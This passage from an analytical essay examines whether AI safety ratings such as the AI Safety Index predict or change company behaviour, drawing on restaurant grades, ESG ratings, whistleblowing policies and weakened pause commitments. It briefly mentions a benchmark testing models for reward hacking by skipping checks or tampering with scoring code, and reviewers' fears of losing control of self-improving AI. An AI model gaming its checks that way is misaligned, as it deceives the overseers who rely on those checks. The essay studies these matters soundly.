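The same problem affects financial restatements. Daines and colleagues note that a company needs some minimum of good governance for anyone to discover errors in its accounts. A rater who deducts marks for every disclosed incident therefore rewards companies that don't look for incidents or don't disclose what they find. Ignoring incidents would also be a mistake, because some reveal serious carelessness. A rater could instead judge how a company found an incident, how quickly it reported it and what it changed afterwards, and compare rates only in tests that an outsider ran the same way for every company. Incidents that victims discover are also more comparable, since the company can't decide whether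 to notice them.

The AI Safety Index now has an indicator on serious incidents. If the next edition counts the break-ins of 2026 in its grades, researchers can't use them to test whether those grades predict safer behaviour, because the grades will already reflect them.

### How many companies a test would need

Even with perfect data on all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, a test would miss all but the strongest relationships between scores and good behaviour. With so few companies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and few relationships in this field are that strong. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would detect it only about one time in five. A finding of "no significant relationship" would therefore be almost no evidence that the scores don't predict behaviour.

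If the index predicted incidents about as well as an organisation's safety climate predicts injuries, a correlation of 0.24, researchers would need about 130 companies for a good chance of detecting it. There may never be that many companies at the frontier of AI.

Testing more models doesn't solve the problem of having few companies to compare. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models for shortcuts such as skipping checks or tampering with the code that scores them. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, so a study of how companies govern safety would still have a sample of four. Repeated editions of the index help only a little, because a company that scored well in July will probably score well in December.

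Researchers may learn more by following individual companies over time. If a company adopts a practice such as outside testing before internal use, researchers could compare its models' behaviour before and after with that of companies that changed nothing, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with safety certificates. The AI Security Institute and Gray Swan would have to keep running the same tests for several years while the models improve.

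## Do ratings change what companies do?

A rating that predicts accidents badly could still prevent some, if companies act more safely because they know someone is grading them. To find out, researchers have to separate the effect of the rating from the effects of other events at the time, such as a new law or a scandal.

### How a grade could help or backfire

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what it calls "reputational pressure" to change what companies do. A bad grade could also cost a company customers, investors or job applicants. Regulators can borrow a rater's criteria. Wan and colleagues report that the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, contributed to the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. A scorecard can also show that a practice is feasible. If one developer lets outsiders test its model before release, its rivals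 will find it harder to argue that this is impractical.

A rating can also have effects that its makers don't want. A company can publish a document that earns credit but changes nothing inside the company, or word its promises to suit the rubric. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index have no safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, they got some credit in that domain for signing broader commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". A company that expects a bad grade can also stop cooperating.

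### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence on the effects of ratings comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in Los Angeles County. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting these restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

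*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined restaurant inspection results with tax records of revenue and with hospital admissions across California. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

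The hospital result mattered most because it didn't depend on inspectors' grades, which might have become more lenient once a low grade could cost an owner money. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified.

Ho and colleagues re-examined that finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They reproduced it with data for the original years, then added hospital records going back to 1983 and laboratory reports of illness. The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak across southern California, probably caused mainly by eggs from a single ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, so illness was already falling when Los Angeles County introduced grade cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate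 fell by 20% there and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998 too. None of them had changed its grading rules, but the model still estimated a drop of about 24% in food-related admissions there, against 27% in Los Angeles. When the researchers corrected the model and compared Los Angeles with these neighbours, the effect of the cards disappeared.

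Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, showing that the fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles was still large compared with central and northern California. They suggested that restaurants elsewhere in the south might have cleaned up in response to the Los Angeles grading rule. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the reply's data still started in 1995, after the outbreak's peak, and that adding two earlier years removed the effect. The critics have the stronger case, since the outbreak explains why illness fell so early and in so many places.

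Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue result is good evidence that customers respond to a clear grade. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant scores posted on Yelp in San Francisco, similarly found that posting the scores cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. But without the hospital result, the higher inspection scores in Los Angeles could partly reflect more lenient scoring. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho found evidence of grade inflation in San Diego, which also grades restaurants.

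### How companies respond to environmental ratings

Investors may see large companies' ratings even if the companies don't display them. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies that received environmental ratings from KLD, the firm whose scores they had earlier compared with pollution records. KLD's decision to cover many more companies let them compare newly rated firms with unrated ones. Companies whose first rating was poor later improved their environmental performance more than the others. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that could improve cheaply.

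Companies may also respond to ratings of their competitors. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that manufacturers without a KLD rating changed their toxic emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. Managers at the unrated companies may have expected KLD to rate them next. The finding suggests that ratings work best in industries that are already highly regulated.

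A good rating can lead companies to do less of what earned it. In the early 1990s KLD labelled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) that companies with the label cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%, and companies without it did not increase theirs. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared looking wasteful to shareholders or attracting scrutiny. The two groups' giving had differed consistently for years beforehand, so the fall was probably not just a return to normal after a few generous years.

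Many shareholders would rather companies not spend money on charity, and some may also object to delaying a model's release for safety. If so, praising a company for its caution could lead those shareholders to press it to be less cautious.

### Who published a whistleblowing policy, and when

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign with the same demand. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic had both done so, which suggests that ratings can change what companies do, though the order of events makes their influence less clear.

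| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI opens an anonymous hotline for staff |
| May to July 2024 | Public row over OpenAI's agreements with departing staff |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy |
| December 2024 | First AI Safety Index |
| July 2025 | The index and AIWI call for companies to publish |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers |
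| Late 2025 | Anthropic prepares to publish its policy |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 12 January 2026 | OpenAI announces a revised policy |

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy before any edition of the index existed. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* links that decision to the row over OpenAI's agreements. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was publishing a "recently revised" version, but did not say why it had made the changes. The announcement names the California Attorney General among the officials to whom staff may report concerns. That suggests OpenAI was updating the policy for the new law at least as much as responding to campaigners.

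Anthropic's decision is a more plausible example of outside scrutiny influencing a company. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that the company seemed to be acting without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 and knew that the law was coming. It is also hard to separate the effect of the index from that of the campaign, because AIWI helped the institute research the quality of whistleblowing policies for its grades.

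Publishing a whistleblowing policy also doesn't make it safe to use. The Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and checking that the system works. Transformer reported that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Koch wants companies to publish figures on how many staff use these channels and what happens to their reports, but OpenAI had not committed to this when the article appeared. Another company, which Koch would not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

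### Meta rises and xAI stops answering

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's rise required little improvement, because the December scores for fourth and sixth place were only 0.07 apart. But xAI's score fell by almost half.

Reviewers credited Meta with more testing and a framework that covers risks and threats in more detail. Meta may have wanted a better grade, but it also had to prepare for American and European rules that require such frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records no answer from Meta in July 2025, but Meta completed the questionnaire in 2026, which itself earns credit.

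xAI went the other way. It had answered the questionnaire for every earlier edition but not for this one, and its grades fell from C to D for information sharing and from D to F for governance. Its silence probably cost it some marks. But the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A shortage of safety staff could explain both the lower grades and the unanswered form. xAI has not given its reasons. When journalists asked about the December 2025 index, it sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

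Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", though outsiders can't check those discussions. He also pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer the survey. Three of seven answered in July 2025. Five of eight did so that December, as Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and the number was still five, out of nine, in July 2026.

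If low grades affected AI companies the way KLD's ratings affected polluters, the companies with the lowest scores should have improved most. Meta, one of the five lowest in December 2025, scored higher in July, but the other seven companies in both editions scored lower. Half a year is a short time, though, and the institute had added two indicators on real-world harms and military use. The reviewers may also have marked more strictly as the models became more dangerous.

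### Transparency scores since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running annual rating of AI companies' openness, but its method has changed.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | The index team |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | The companies, in reports to the team |
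| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Mostly new | Seven companies, and the team for the other six |

The rise in 2024 is the clearest sign of an AI rating changing what companies do. According to Wan and colleagues, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and this explains much of the 21-point increase. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models, and others explained how they enforce their rules for users. These disclosures are directly linked to the index because the companies made them in reports written at the index team's request. Some companies also set up internal procedures for producing the reports.

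This shows only that a disclosure index can get companies to disclose more. The scores don't show that companies changed how they train or test their models, though outsiders who know more may be able to push for such changes.

The gains were also fragile. The fall in the average to 41 is weak evidence of this by itself, since the team replaced most of the indicators. But AI21 Labs reported its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which the new indicators can't explain. Companies' rankings also changed a great deal. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

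### Weaker promises to pause

The main evidence against ratings changing what companies do is that the four highest-ranked companies in the AI Safety Index all weakened their promises to pause while they were being graded. Such promises matter because they are supposed to hold even when stopping is expensive.

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its original policy to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

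Anthropic (2026) explained the change in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*. It said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months. But it gave three reasons why the policy could not continue as it was:

- Tests can't show clearly when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer proves that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high either.
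- Governments have acted slowly, and American policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public, non-binding goals and publishes a risk report every three to six months.

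Competition was also part of Anthropic's reasoning. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. The argument has some force, because if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful company may produce the dangerous model almost as soon.

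The other three companies also loosened their promises. Reviewers told the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers mainly object that every company now makes its caution depend on the others', so no company has to stop first and each has a reason to copy the least careful.

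Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further on the Future of Life Institute's website, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's explanation doesn't support a claim that strong, since the company still lists safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do. But those plans are weaker than a promise to stop, and Anthropic calls its new goals public targets "rather than" hard commitments.

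By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. The institute objects that these proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

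Dropping the promises did little to lower the companies' grades in the index. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Google DeepMind fell from a C+ to a C in the Safety Frameworks domain, but Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- and Meta from a D+ to a C-. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise but praised its framework for detailed thresholds, a named officer in charge and outside reviews of its risk reports. A company can therefore drop a demanding promise, add easier commitments, and get a better grade. Raters could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for commitments to stop, so that other strengths can't make up for dropping them.

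Nobody knows what the companies would have done without ratings. They might have weakened their promises sooner or further. But published grades were clearly not enough to make them keep promises that they thought would put them behind their competitors.

### First place as reassurance

Anthropic has ranked first in every edition of the AI Safety Index, and readers who see only the ranking could easily conclude that the company is safe. One of the reviewers similarly complained of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

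The same reviewers harshly criticised Anthropic, the company they ranked first. According to the Future of Life Institute, several described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to build AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing that risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse its retreat on pausing.

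Max Tegmark signed the statement, although four months earlier the institute he leads had ranked Anthropic first of the nine companies in its index. The statement judged Anthropic against what its signatories think safety requires, and a company can lead its competitors and still fall far short of that. Even the index gave Anthropic only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety.

Because the ranking compares companies, it can still help an engineer choose between Anthropic and xAI, but an investor or official can't tell from Anthropic's rank whether its safeguards are good enough.
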